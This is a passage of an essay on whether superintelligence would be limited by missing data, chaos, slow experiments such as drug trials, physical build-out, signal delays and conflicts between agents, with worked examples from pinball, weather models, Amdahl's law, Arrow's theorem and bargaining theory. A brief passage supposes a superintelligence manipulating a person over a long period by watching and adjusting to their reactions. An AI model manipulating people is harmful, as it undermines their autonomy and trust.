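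Other data might distinguish between laws of gravity, if someone collects them at the right scale. An apple that falls one metre gets slightly closer to the centre of the Earth. Gravity's pull on it rises by about 3 parts in 10 million on the way down if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and by about 5 parts in 10 million if it weakens with the cube. No webcam can detect the difference. Two apples half a metre apart also attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a lead ball of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance in an enclosure that kept out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was finer still, and included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

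titotal's post shows the reader a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, then reveals that both came from computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have found either theory there.

Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be one hypothesis among others, and that modest claim holds up, because mathematics can supply hypotheses without data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved space decades before Einstein needed it. The spaceship is also a better clue than titotal allows, because Einstein built general relativity on the idea that gravity and steady acceleration are indistinguishable to someone inside a small closed room. But an engineer can't do much with general relativity while it is only one of many candidate theories.

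### Unread, unmeasured and lost

Sometimes existing data already contains an answer that nobody has extracted. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit since 1859, so when Einstein completed his theory in 1915, he could test it against their records without a new observation. Extra intelligence helps most with questions like this. Nobody knows how many of them the medical literature could answer, so Kelly is too confident about ageing. *Think Twice* mentions a possible workaround, repairing the damage of ageing faster than it accumulates without fully understanding the cell. The knowledge to do that may already exist, though the essay offers no evidence that it does.

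Other questions need new observations. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 10,000 for reasons nobody understands. About 30,000 people would have to take it for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A superintelligence that could recognise the vulnerable patients from their genes would need far fewer volunteers, but it would first have to learn from other observations which genes matter.

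In the remaining cases, the information no longer exists in any form that anyone could collect. Equal glasses of water at 20 and 60 degrees mix to 40, as do glasses at 30 and 50, so no one can tell from the final temperature which pair was mixed. In principle the difference persists in the motions of molecules, but some of the heat has escaped into the room and some as radiation. If a diary burned a century ago, the light its pages reflected before the fire is now a hundred light years away, and nothing can overtake it. Yudkowsky's account of the limits covers this case too, since no analysis, however clever, can extract information about the answer from a bit that has no correlation with it.

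Hassanzadeh and colleagues found signs of this loss in the atmosphere by training AI models to run the weather backwards. On the same records, their model could usefully forecast large-scale pressure patterns up to 9.1 days ahead but reconstruct them only 6.5 days back. Friction and mixing smooth out differences over time, so different past states lead to nearly the same present state.

Lost information can be hard to distinguish from information that no one has yet managed to read. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 charred a library of scrolls at Herculaneum, and many crumble when unrolled. Since 2023, researchers have used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages inside scrolls that are still rolled up.

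### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Forecasts can fail for lack of data even when people know the relevant laws exactly. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If δ is the error in the first measurement and λ is the rate of growth, the error after a time t is δe^(λt). Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The error reaches Δ at

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

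which is the prediction horizon. Measuring a thousand times more finely divides δ by 1,000, and this adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. The next thousandfold improvement adds the same amount again. Quanta Magazine (2025) compares the process to ignorance spreading leftwards through the digits of a number, from the decimal places to the tens.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts worked through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the others. Suppose the ball is slightly off its expected path when it hits a disk:

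1. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets the surface at a slightly different angle. The difference is at least the error divided by the radius, 2 centimetres.
2. Reflection doubles the difference in angle.
3. Over the 5 centimetres to the next disk, the error in position grows to at least 2 × 5/2 = 5 times its earlier size.

The growth rate λ is therefore at least ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce. With growth at exactly that rate, the error reaches 2 centimetres, the radius of a disk, after the following number of bounces:

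| Error at the start | Bounces until the error is 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | 11.9 |

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring its position more precisely than the width of an atom. That limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle permits a precision of roughly 10^-17 metres, and gravitational-wave detectors already register movements of their mirrors much smaller than an atom. But a precision ten million times finer than an atom's width would extend the prediction only from 12 bounces to about 22.

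Even perfect measurement would not settle every question. The physicist Cristopher Moore designed an imaginary pinball machine, described in Quanta Magazine, that behaves like a Turing machine, with the ball's starting position as its data. Some questions about where the ball will eventually go are undecidable, like the halting problem.

Much about a chaotic system can still be predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2040, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. AI Impacts notes that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such statistical patterns. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

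### Why weather may be harder than pinball

The horizon formula sets no upper limit on how far ahead an agent could predict if it kept improving its instruments, though the effort required would rise rapidly. Weather forecasts may have a limit however good the instruments are. Large pressure systems last for days and clouds for minutes or hours, and errors in small structures grow faster than errors in large ones. Better instruments therefore leave smaller errors, but those errors grow faster.

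Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, propose that an error of size E grows at the rate aE^(−β), where a and β are positive constants. The rate rises without limit as the error shrinks, and the horizon becomes

t = (Δ^β − δ^β) / (aβ).

Even as the initial error δ approaches zero, the forecast horizon t never exceeds Δ^β/(aβ). Fitting the formula to published experiments with an American weather model gave a = 0.1 per day and β = 0.63, with the largest possible error set to 1. If a forecast counts as useless only when its error reaches that maximum (Δ = 1), an initial error of 10 per cent of the maximum gives a horizon of 12.2 days, 1 per cent gives 15.0 and 0.1 per cent gives 15.7, while the limit is 15.9. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) finds a steeper pattern in simplified models of turbulent flow, where halving an error makes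 it grow four times as fast.

Early computer models of large-scale weather suggested that errors double about every five days, according to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026). If errors of every size grew at that rate, as in ordinary chaos, measuring a thousand times more finely would add 50 days to a forecast. In Brisch and Kantz's formula, reducing a 10 per cent error by the same factor adds less than four days.

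Whether weather prediction has a limit near two weeks is in dispute. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) took forecasts by the AI model GraphCast for 732 starting times in 2020. For each forecast, they used the weather that followed to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would have made it more accurate. The changes were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, yet they cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of more precise calculations, the forecasts stayed useful for about 27 days. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

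But Vonich and Hakim found those starting conditions with hindsight, which no forecaster has. In a chaotic model, tiny changes at the start can greatly alter the forecast, so some of the changes they found may compensate for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

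AI models are also doubtful evidence of how errors grow in the real atmosphere. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They ran a version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time and found that errors in it grew more like they do in physics-based models, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version that advances 24 hours at a time. Leaving out detail apparently helps a model predict the large-scale weather, which is surprising if tiny errors matter as much as the butterfly effect implies. Still, the two-week limit is unproven but remains a reasonable guess until someone makes useful forecasts of individual days a month ahead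 in real time.

### Skill where prediction fails

AI Impacts uses three games to illustrate how much better than humans a machine could be at a task. Noughts and crosses leaves no room for improvement, because almost everyone can learn to play it perfectly. Chess left a great deal, and machines now play it much better than people do. Predicting a pinball's path many bounces ahead leaves hardly any, because the task is impossible for humans and machines alike.

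In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but argues that people are probably far below them in many fields. He cites the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting world events. Its best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Most superforecasters had no special expertise in the subjects.

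In a chaotic system where errors grow at a fixed rate, tripling the forecast horizon requires cubing Δ/δ, the ratio of the tolerable error to the initial error, for example from 100 to a million. The superforecasters certainly didn't have information 10,000 times more precise than everyone else's. They made better use of the information available, so the ordinary forecasters cannot have been close to the limit of what it allowed.

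Sotala expects machines to do better still, because people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. His evidence shows that it is possible to forecast better than the average forecaster, but it is much less informative about how far the best could be surpassed. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think trained people already forecast elections about as well as anyone could, might accept all of this evidence. Sotala himself cites a study in which experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting is impossible. In their example, the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can know how.

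Chaos may also make individual people hard to predict. AI Impacts found that chaos is at least possible on almost every scale relevant to human behaviour, from single neurons to societies. If it does affect behaviour in practice, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. It could still watch how the person reacted and adjust.

Sotala makes this point about plans in general. In most games, expert players can't compute a winning strategy from the first move, but they respond to each new position better than novices do. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that if unpredictability made effective planning impossible, as many arguments from chaos imply, people couldn't plan either. The important factor is how much regularity people have left undiscovered, and chaos theory gives no reason to think it is only a little.

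Heninger observes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, then send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. The twelve-bounce limit on predicting the ball therefore doesn't limit their score.

Control is also possible inside the chaotic region. Suppose a machine could measure the ball's position to within a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back onto its path. The error would never grow much beyond 5 millimetres between corrections, so the machine could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely while predicting only one bounce ahead. It would have to react quickly and be allowed to touch the ball. An agent trying to steer a hurricane would face the same requirements on a far larger scale, so persuading people not to build on the coast may be a better way to limit the damage.

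When an unpredictable event can't be controlled, insurance can make it affordable. If 10,000 farms each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing their crop to hail, no farmer knows who will be hit, but the insurer can expect about 100 claims, usually between 80 and 120. Better statistics would let a superintelligence set fairer premiums, but they would not help much if a single storm could destroy every farm, because the insurer would then face the same uncertainty as the farmers.

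## Processes that take their own time

Kelly's other argument against thinkism was that experiments take time. Faster thinking can shorten the design of a trial and the analysis of its results, but if the trial has to follow patients for a year, that step still takes a year.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point about processors in 1967. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

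S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, of which four are thinking and six are trials, so that p is 0.4. Thinking ten times faster shortens the project to 6.4 years, a speed-up of 1.56. Instant thinking shortens it to six years, a speed-up of 1.67, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that without changing the trials. (Economists use a more general model, in which one input can partly replace another.)

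### Where the years go

Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says early drug discovery takes 2.5 to 4 years with traditional methods and 12 to 18 months with its own. The trial figures in the table come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Stage | Purpose | Usual duration | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
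| Early discovery | Find a molecule worth developing | 2.5 to 4 years | |
| Phase 1 | Check safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | See whether it seems to work | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | Compare it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

If "several months" means six months, the trials take 2 to 6.5 years. Making early discovery instant would then make the whole process 1.4 to 3 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because discovery includes making and testing molecules as well as thinking, and the table leaves out the FDA's review and the gaps between trials.

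Insilico used AI both to pick the protein that its drug rentosertib acts on and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, the design took 18 months, Phase 1 began in November 2021, and a small Phase 2 trial ran from July 2023 to June 2024. Insilico announced the start of Phase 3 in July 2026, with 320 patients due to receive treatment for 52 weeks. Even if all of them had started on the first day, the project would last at least 86 months from the start of design to the final dose. Instant design would have saved 18 of those months, making the project only 1.26 times as fast.

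Yet treating patients with the disease took only about 15 of the remaining 68 months, with 12 weeks in Phase 2 and 52 weeks in Phase 3. The rest went on trials in healthy volunteers, recruitment, analysis and preparation, including two years between the end of Phase 2 and the start of Phase 3. Most of these delays are contingent limits. With instant design, perfect organisation and willing regulators, the same tests on the same number of patients might fit into less than two years.

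### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

As of November 2026, no drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, which had gone through Phase 3 trials with nearly 3,000 patients. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that in one trial the drug completely cleared the skin of 35 per cent of patients in 16 weeks, compared with 14 per cent for a rival pill. The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027. But people dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI discovery, because Nimbus, the company that found it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

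IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that 117 drugs developed with some help from AI, from 63 companies, had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and only eight had completed Phase 2. The other 109 haven't necessarily failed, since a drug that entered trials recently has had no time to finish Phase 2. But Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, dropped three drugs in May 2025 while cutting costs, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025).

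The evidence for rentosertib is promising but limited. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial divided 71 patients among four groups, so each average comes from about 20 people at most.

Money has not removed the wait. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind's work on predicting protein shapes, raised $5 billion in November 2026 while still preparing its first human trials (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works in patients, to a slow toll booth fed by seven lanes of traffic, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than a Toyota.

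The industry's record before AI is consistent with this. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* notes that the number of drugs in development doubled while FDA approvals stayed around 50 a year. Formation Bio develops drugs, so it has an interest in concluding that development is the bottleneck, but the flat approval numbers are public record.

### Ways to shorten the slow part

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow steps stay as they are. A superintelligence would presumably try to change them, and there are several ways to do so.

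One way to speed up a process is to run its steps at the same time. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) explains the limit on this speedup using the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. One processor needs 1,023 additions to sum 1,024 numbers, but many processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Calculating the paths of three planets that pull on each other can't be divided up this way, because each position depends on the last. Drug research involves both kinds of work. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand drugs at once, but treating fifty-two groups of patients for a week each can't replace treating one group for a year.

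Laboratories can run some experiments at the same time that would normally follow one another. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, and each has two possible results that determine which experiment comes next. A developer with enough equipment could run all 1,023 experiments that might be needed at once, and finish in the time of one. This works only if the developer can foresee what each result would suggest, and if no experiment needs material that an earlier one produces. It would also be hard to justify on human volunteers, since most of them would take part in experiments that turned out to be irrelevant.

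Trials can also use an earlier indicator of the outcome. Patients with pulmonary fibrosis typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, so a trial that measured survival would be slow. Trials of rentosertib measure lung capacity instead. But a drug may improve the indicator without improving the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. When a large trial later compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the patients on the drugs died more than twice as often.

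Indicators are most valuable, and hardest to check, where the outcome takes decades. Amodei suggests that reliable markers of ageing may be the most important thing needed to extend human life, because they would let researchers run rounds of experiments quickly. He adds that the markers must remain reliable once researchers start choosing drugs by how they affect the markers. Blood samples that hospitals stored decades ago can show which markers predicted a long life, but not whether a new drug that improves a marker will lengthen anyone's life. The direct way to find that out is to wait and see how long people who take the drug live.

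Researchers can test drugs in simulations, animals and cell cultures without waiting for results in patients, but these models have a poor record so far. In *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell, a biotech founder who studies research productivity, says that the roughly 90 per cent of projects that fail in people had presumably worked well in mice and cell lines. Better models would make many trials unnecessary. If 10 out of 100 candidates work, a model that keeps all 10 and rejects 81 of the other 90 leaves 19 to test. Each of those 19 would still take as long to test as before. People could skip these trials only once the model's predictions had matched enough real trial results for them to trust it.

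The remaining approach is to make drugs that are easier to test. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to distinguish so small a benefit from chance. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each of two groups is

n ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²,

where σ measures how much patients differ from one another and δ is the average difference the drug makes. If δ is a fifth of σ, each group needs about 400 patients. If the drug works four times as well, 25 are enough. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, though he thinks two would have been enough.

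The vaccines had another advantage: they were tested in the middle of a pandemic, so unvaccinated volunteers began falling ill within weeks. A strong effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but it doesn't make the effect appear sooner. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed the hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens and early twenties. No trial that ended at birth could have revealed this, however many women took part. A superintelligence might have predicted the danger from the chemistry and animal experiments, but it would have had to rely on that prediction until the daughters grew up.

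### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Besides analysing data, they would run the research by controlling laboratory robots or telling people which experiments to do. He thinks the results could include preventing most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

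Amodei's argument rests on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, which he thinks drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as gene editing with CRISPR. He thinks more intelligence could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, for three reasons. First, the same few people often make several of them, which points to skill rather than luck. Second, many could have been made much earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a general editing tool for another 25 years. Third, successful projects were often cheap and unfashionable, so huge resources can't have been the main requirement.

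He considers a hundredfold speed-up less likely, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, even though a thousand years in ten is the same average pace. The shorter period is harder because of a fixed delay. If research needs several rounds of experiments and each takes months, almost nothing can be finished in the first year, but once the rounds are under way, many projects can go through them in parallel. He thinks a decade is still long enough to transform medicine, at about a year per drug and a few attempts at each.

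Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, expects the opposite, that regulation and clinical trials will hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. She compares medicine to housing, which has become more expensive even though the technology to build better homes has existed for decades. When she said this to an employee of an AI company, he replied that AI would soon be extremely persuasive. If he is right, AI might persuade governments to adopt better rules, but it would still take a long time to see whether a drug has stopped a slow disease. Dogum (2026), in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, is also highly doubtful that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

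Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* takes a position between these views. Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) is the long decline in the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research. The essay agrees that the rising cost of clinical development is the main cause, but argues that AI will still produce more and better medicines. Both claims can be true because a better drug is more likely to pass its trials. By the FDA's figures, about 6 in 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. If choosing better targets raised the Phase 2 pass rate from 33 to 66 per cent, the same number of Phase 1 trials would yield twice as many successful drugs. None of them would arrive sooner, and the industry would have to run more Phase 3 trials.

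Other critics find Amodei too cautious. They object that he seems to assume AI will stay only somewhat smarter than the best people throughout the period, when it might become far smarter and far more numerous. Such systems could put more intellectual effort into speeding up experiments than civilisation has ever put into any subject, and perhaps invent molecular-scale tools that do in minutes what cell cultures now do in weeks. This is a fair criticism of any fixed estimate of the speed-up, such as tenfold. It is stronger for laboratory work than for research on ageing, because ageing itself unfolds over decades.

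The slow progress of AI-designed drugs up to late 2026 doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, because the period it covers begins only when AI can do everything a biologist does. But it does support Teslo's point that speeding up discovery alone achieves little. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on AI speeding up the later stages too, and on governments allowing it to.

### Factories that build factories

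Machines that think quickly would still have to wait for someone to build power stations and factories, and the wait would depend on how fast the builders could multiply. According to Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, humanity's growth has gone through three stages, with doubling times of about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can expand. He finds that physical output would double roughly every year. Growth today is much slower mainly because there aren't enough workers to staff extra factories, so people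 consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An automated economy could build its own workers and reinvest far more. Even if it reinvested only half its output, that output would double every 20 months.

The robots need not be a large expense. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks working day and night. Binder finds that robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change the result.

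Construction time matters more, as a simple model shows. Suppose existing machines build new ones at a yearly rate a, but each new machine starts work only after a delay of τ years. The machines that start work today were begun when the stock was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), where g is the growth rate. Steady growth therefore requires

g = a e^(−gτ).

If the stock would double every year without any delay, a is 0.69. These are the doubling times with and without a one-year delay:

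| Productivity of the machines | No delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 months | 19 months |
| 10 times higher | 1.2 months | 5.5 months |
| 100 times higher | 4 days | 2.7 months |

With the delay, making the machines a hundred times as productive speeds up growth only sevenfold. A superintelligence that wanted faster growth would have to shorten the building work itself, for example by using prefabricated parts instead of concrete that takes weeks to harden. Binder's far more detailed calculation also includes construction delays and still gives a doubling time well under two years.

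The start would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make more. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, and total output takes several years to double for the first time. He assumes 2017 production methods throughout, so better technology could make all these figures too pessimistic. But he also notes that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and that replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time toward two years.

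Binder also assumes AI that can do any job a person can, which does not exist yet. He says his own attempts to automate his job have failed. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. That is too optimistic if the remaining task takes years to learn, though the growth might be delayed only by the length of the training. He expects regulation to slow the build-out but not to stop it, because any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than those that did not.

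Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for far shorter doubling times, down to a week. They describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without them, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. Living things show that physics allows rapid copying. Duckweed can double in about two days, and some bacteria in twenty minutes. But a self-reproducing factory would have to make computer chips, which duckweed does not, and nobody has built a factory that can reproduce itself in anything close to a week.

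The limit on energy would still apply. Davidson and colleagues estimated that there is room for energy supply to rise 3,000-fold. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in just under twelve years, and one that doubled every week would reach it in less than three months.

### Signals and slow hands

Some delays come from the speed of light, which engineering can't increase. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth along the surface. To a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, that would feel like about eighteen and a half hours, and a reply would take just as long. Sandberg points out that communication is already close to this limit. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, so the one-way trip would feel like 26 hours to the same mind. Engineers can still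 send far more data at once, but they can't make the first bit arrive much sooner. At the ten-thousandfold speed that Yudkowsky and Soares estimate, the one-way trip at light speed would feel like 11 minutes.

Fast minds therefore have to be small. A person notices a delay of about a tenth of a second in conversation. For a mind running a million times faster, the equivalent delay is a ten-millionth of a second, in which light travels 30 metres. Its parts must be within 15 metres of each other to exchange a signal and a reply in that time. A system that spans the planet could still think at that speed in each of its data centres, but the centres would have to act on their own for what felt like days while they waited for replies from each other.

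Moving things takes longer still. If a robot arm needs one second to pick up a test tube, the fast mind experiences that second as eleven and a half days. Sandberg notes that small actuators respond faster than large ones, which again favours compact machines. Fast sensing is also difficult, because a camera that takes a million times as many pictures per second gets a millionth of the light in each, and noise obscures the picture unless the scene is very bright.

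Waiting need not be unpleasant or wasteful for the machine, which could work on other problems or switch itself off until the answer arrived. A one-year drug trial would correspond to a million years of thought, but it would end on the same date whichever the machine did. Delay matters more when the reward goes to whoever acts first, as Sandberg notes can happen in finance. If a computer beside a stock exchange takes a tenth of a second to react to a price, it will still beat a machine on the far side of the Earth that reacts instantly, because the price takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the distant machine and the order takes at least as long to return.

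## Conflicts and hidden information between agents

Some bottlenecks, such as long drug trials, would slow down even a lone agent. Others arise only among several agents, and people tend to lump these together as coordination problems.

Suppose two farms draw water from the same river. In a dry summer, each wants more than half the water, so their aims conflict. Either farmer might give up some water for money, but neither knows how much the other really needs, and both have a reason to exaggerate. If they agree on shares, the upstream farmer can still open the sluice at night, so the deal means little unless something makes it binding. Even farmers who agree on everything and trust each other completely may wait three years for a permit to build a reservoir.

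Greater intelligence helps with some of these four obstacles more than others. A superintelligence might breed a crop that needs half the water, which would give farmers less reason to fight over it. But it could also make a farmer's exaggerations more convincing.

### Differing aims and Arrow's theorem

Some conflicts have no outcome that satisfies everyone, as when ten families want the only house on a hilltop. More often a compromise exists, and the difficulty is to find an acceptable rule for choosing one. Suppose three neighbours rank three uses for a shared field:

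- Anna: park, school, solar panels
- Ben: school, solar panels, park
- Carla: solar panels, park, school

Two of the three voters prefer the park to the school, two prefer the school to the solar panels, and two prefer the solar panels to the park, so each option loses to another in a majority vote.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Arrow added two modest-looking conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must too, and the group's order of any two options must depend only on how individuals order those two. The only rule that meets all these requirements is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

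Other rules break at least one of Arrow's conditions. Suppose five people each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the park first, then the school, then the solar panels. The other two rank the school first, then the solar panels, then the park. The school wins with seven points to the park's six. But without the solar panels on the list, the park beats the school by three votes to two. The order of the park and the school changes even though nobody has changed their opinion of either. This breaks Arrow's last condition, though many people would accept that.

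A superintelligence could not get round the theorem by thinking harder, because the proof assumes the rankings are already known and covers rules of any complexity. Majority voting still meets all the conditions when there are only two options. It also works when the options lie along a line, such as different tax rates, and everyone prefers rates closer to their own favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other rate.

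Rankings also leave out how much people care. If a machine could measure that, it could add up the strengths of people's preferences, and Arrow's theorem would no longer apply. People would still have to agree on how to compare one person's disappointment with another's, which is partly a moral question. If the machine had to rely on what people told it, everyone would have a reason to overstate their feelings.

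### Private information

Hidden information can prevent a mutually beneficial sale even when there is only one seller and one buyer. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap. Ideally, the object would change hands whenever the buyer values it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can achieve this if both parties pursue their own interest, either can refuse to take part when they expect to lose, and no outsider contributes money.

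In the standard example, both values lie between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Taking 1 to be $1,000, the loss works out as follows:

1. Let g be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. Small gaps are more common than large ones, and the probability density of g is 1 − g.
2. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain per meeting would be the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or $167.
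3. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible procedure makes a sale only when the gap is at least 1/4, or $250.
4. The average gain is then the same integral taken from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or $141.
5. Dividing 9/64 by 1/6 gives 27/32, so the parties get about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

Seven out of sixteen worthwhile sales fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain.

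A very simple procedure does this well. Both parties write down a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had found how rational players would behave in this game. The seller asks for two-thirds of what the object is worth to them plus $250, and the buyer offers two-thirds of what it is worth to them plus $83. If the object is worth $400 to the seller and $600 to the buyer, the seller asks for $517, the buyer offers $483, and there is no sale, although both would have gained from a price of $500. The buyer still does better on average by offering $483 than the full $600, because against a seller who plays this way and whose value the buyer doesn't know, the lower offer earns an average of $61 and the higher one $46.

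More elaborate bargaining can't beat this result. However many rounds and bluffs a game allows, an honest mediator could privately ask both parties for their true values and then play the game for them exactly as they would have played it. Anyone who could gain by lying to this mediator could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which contradicts the assumption that they were already playing as well as possible. Every game therefore has the same outcome as some procedure in which both parties report honestly, and Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to examine such procedures. Their proof already assumes perfect reasoning and a perfect mediator, so superintelligent traders would do no better.

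The obstacle is the cost of giving buyers and sellers a reason to be honest. One method charges the buyer the seller's stated value and pays the seller the buyer's stated value, so neither can get a better price by lying. But if the seller values the item at $400 and the buyer values it at $600, the buyer pays $400, the seller receives $600, and someone else has to supply the other $200, which is the entire gain from the sale. In the standard example, the smallest subsidy that would secure every worthwhile sale averages $167 per meeting, which equals the average gain from those sales per meeting.

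The fraction lost depends on how the values are distributed. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best procedure secures at least half of the possible gains on average for every distribution, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had only shown that the guaranteed fraction was between 0.317 and 0.736.

The loss is smaller where many buyers and sellers compete, and it disappears if the ranges don't overlap. If a machine never costs its maker more than $300 and is always worth at least $500 to the customer, both always gain from trading at a fixed price of $400. Private information causes the greatest losses where the gains from trade are small compared with the uncertainty. If superintelligence made many deals enormously profitable for both sides, private information would prevent fewer of them.

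### Promises that nobody can enforce

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes can't. In his example, two states have to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. It is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both prefer any split that gives each state more than $30. In general, if the prize is worth 1, state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, both prefer any settlement that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B.

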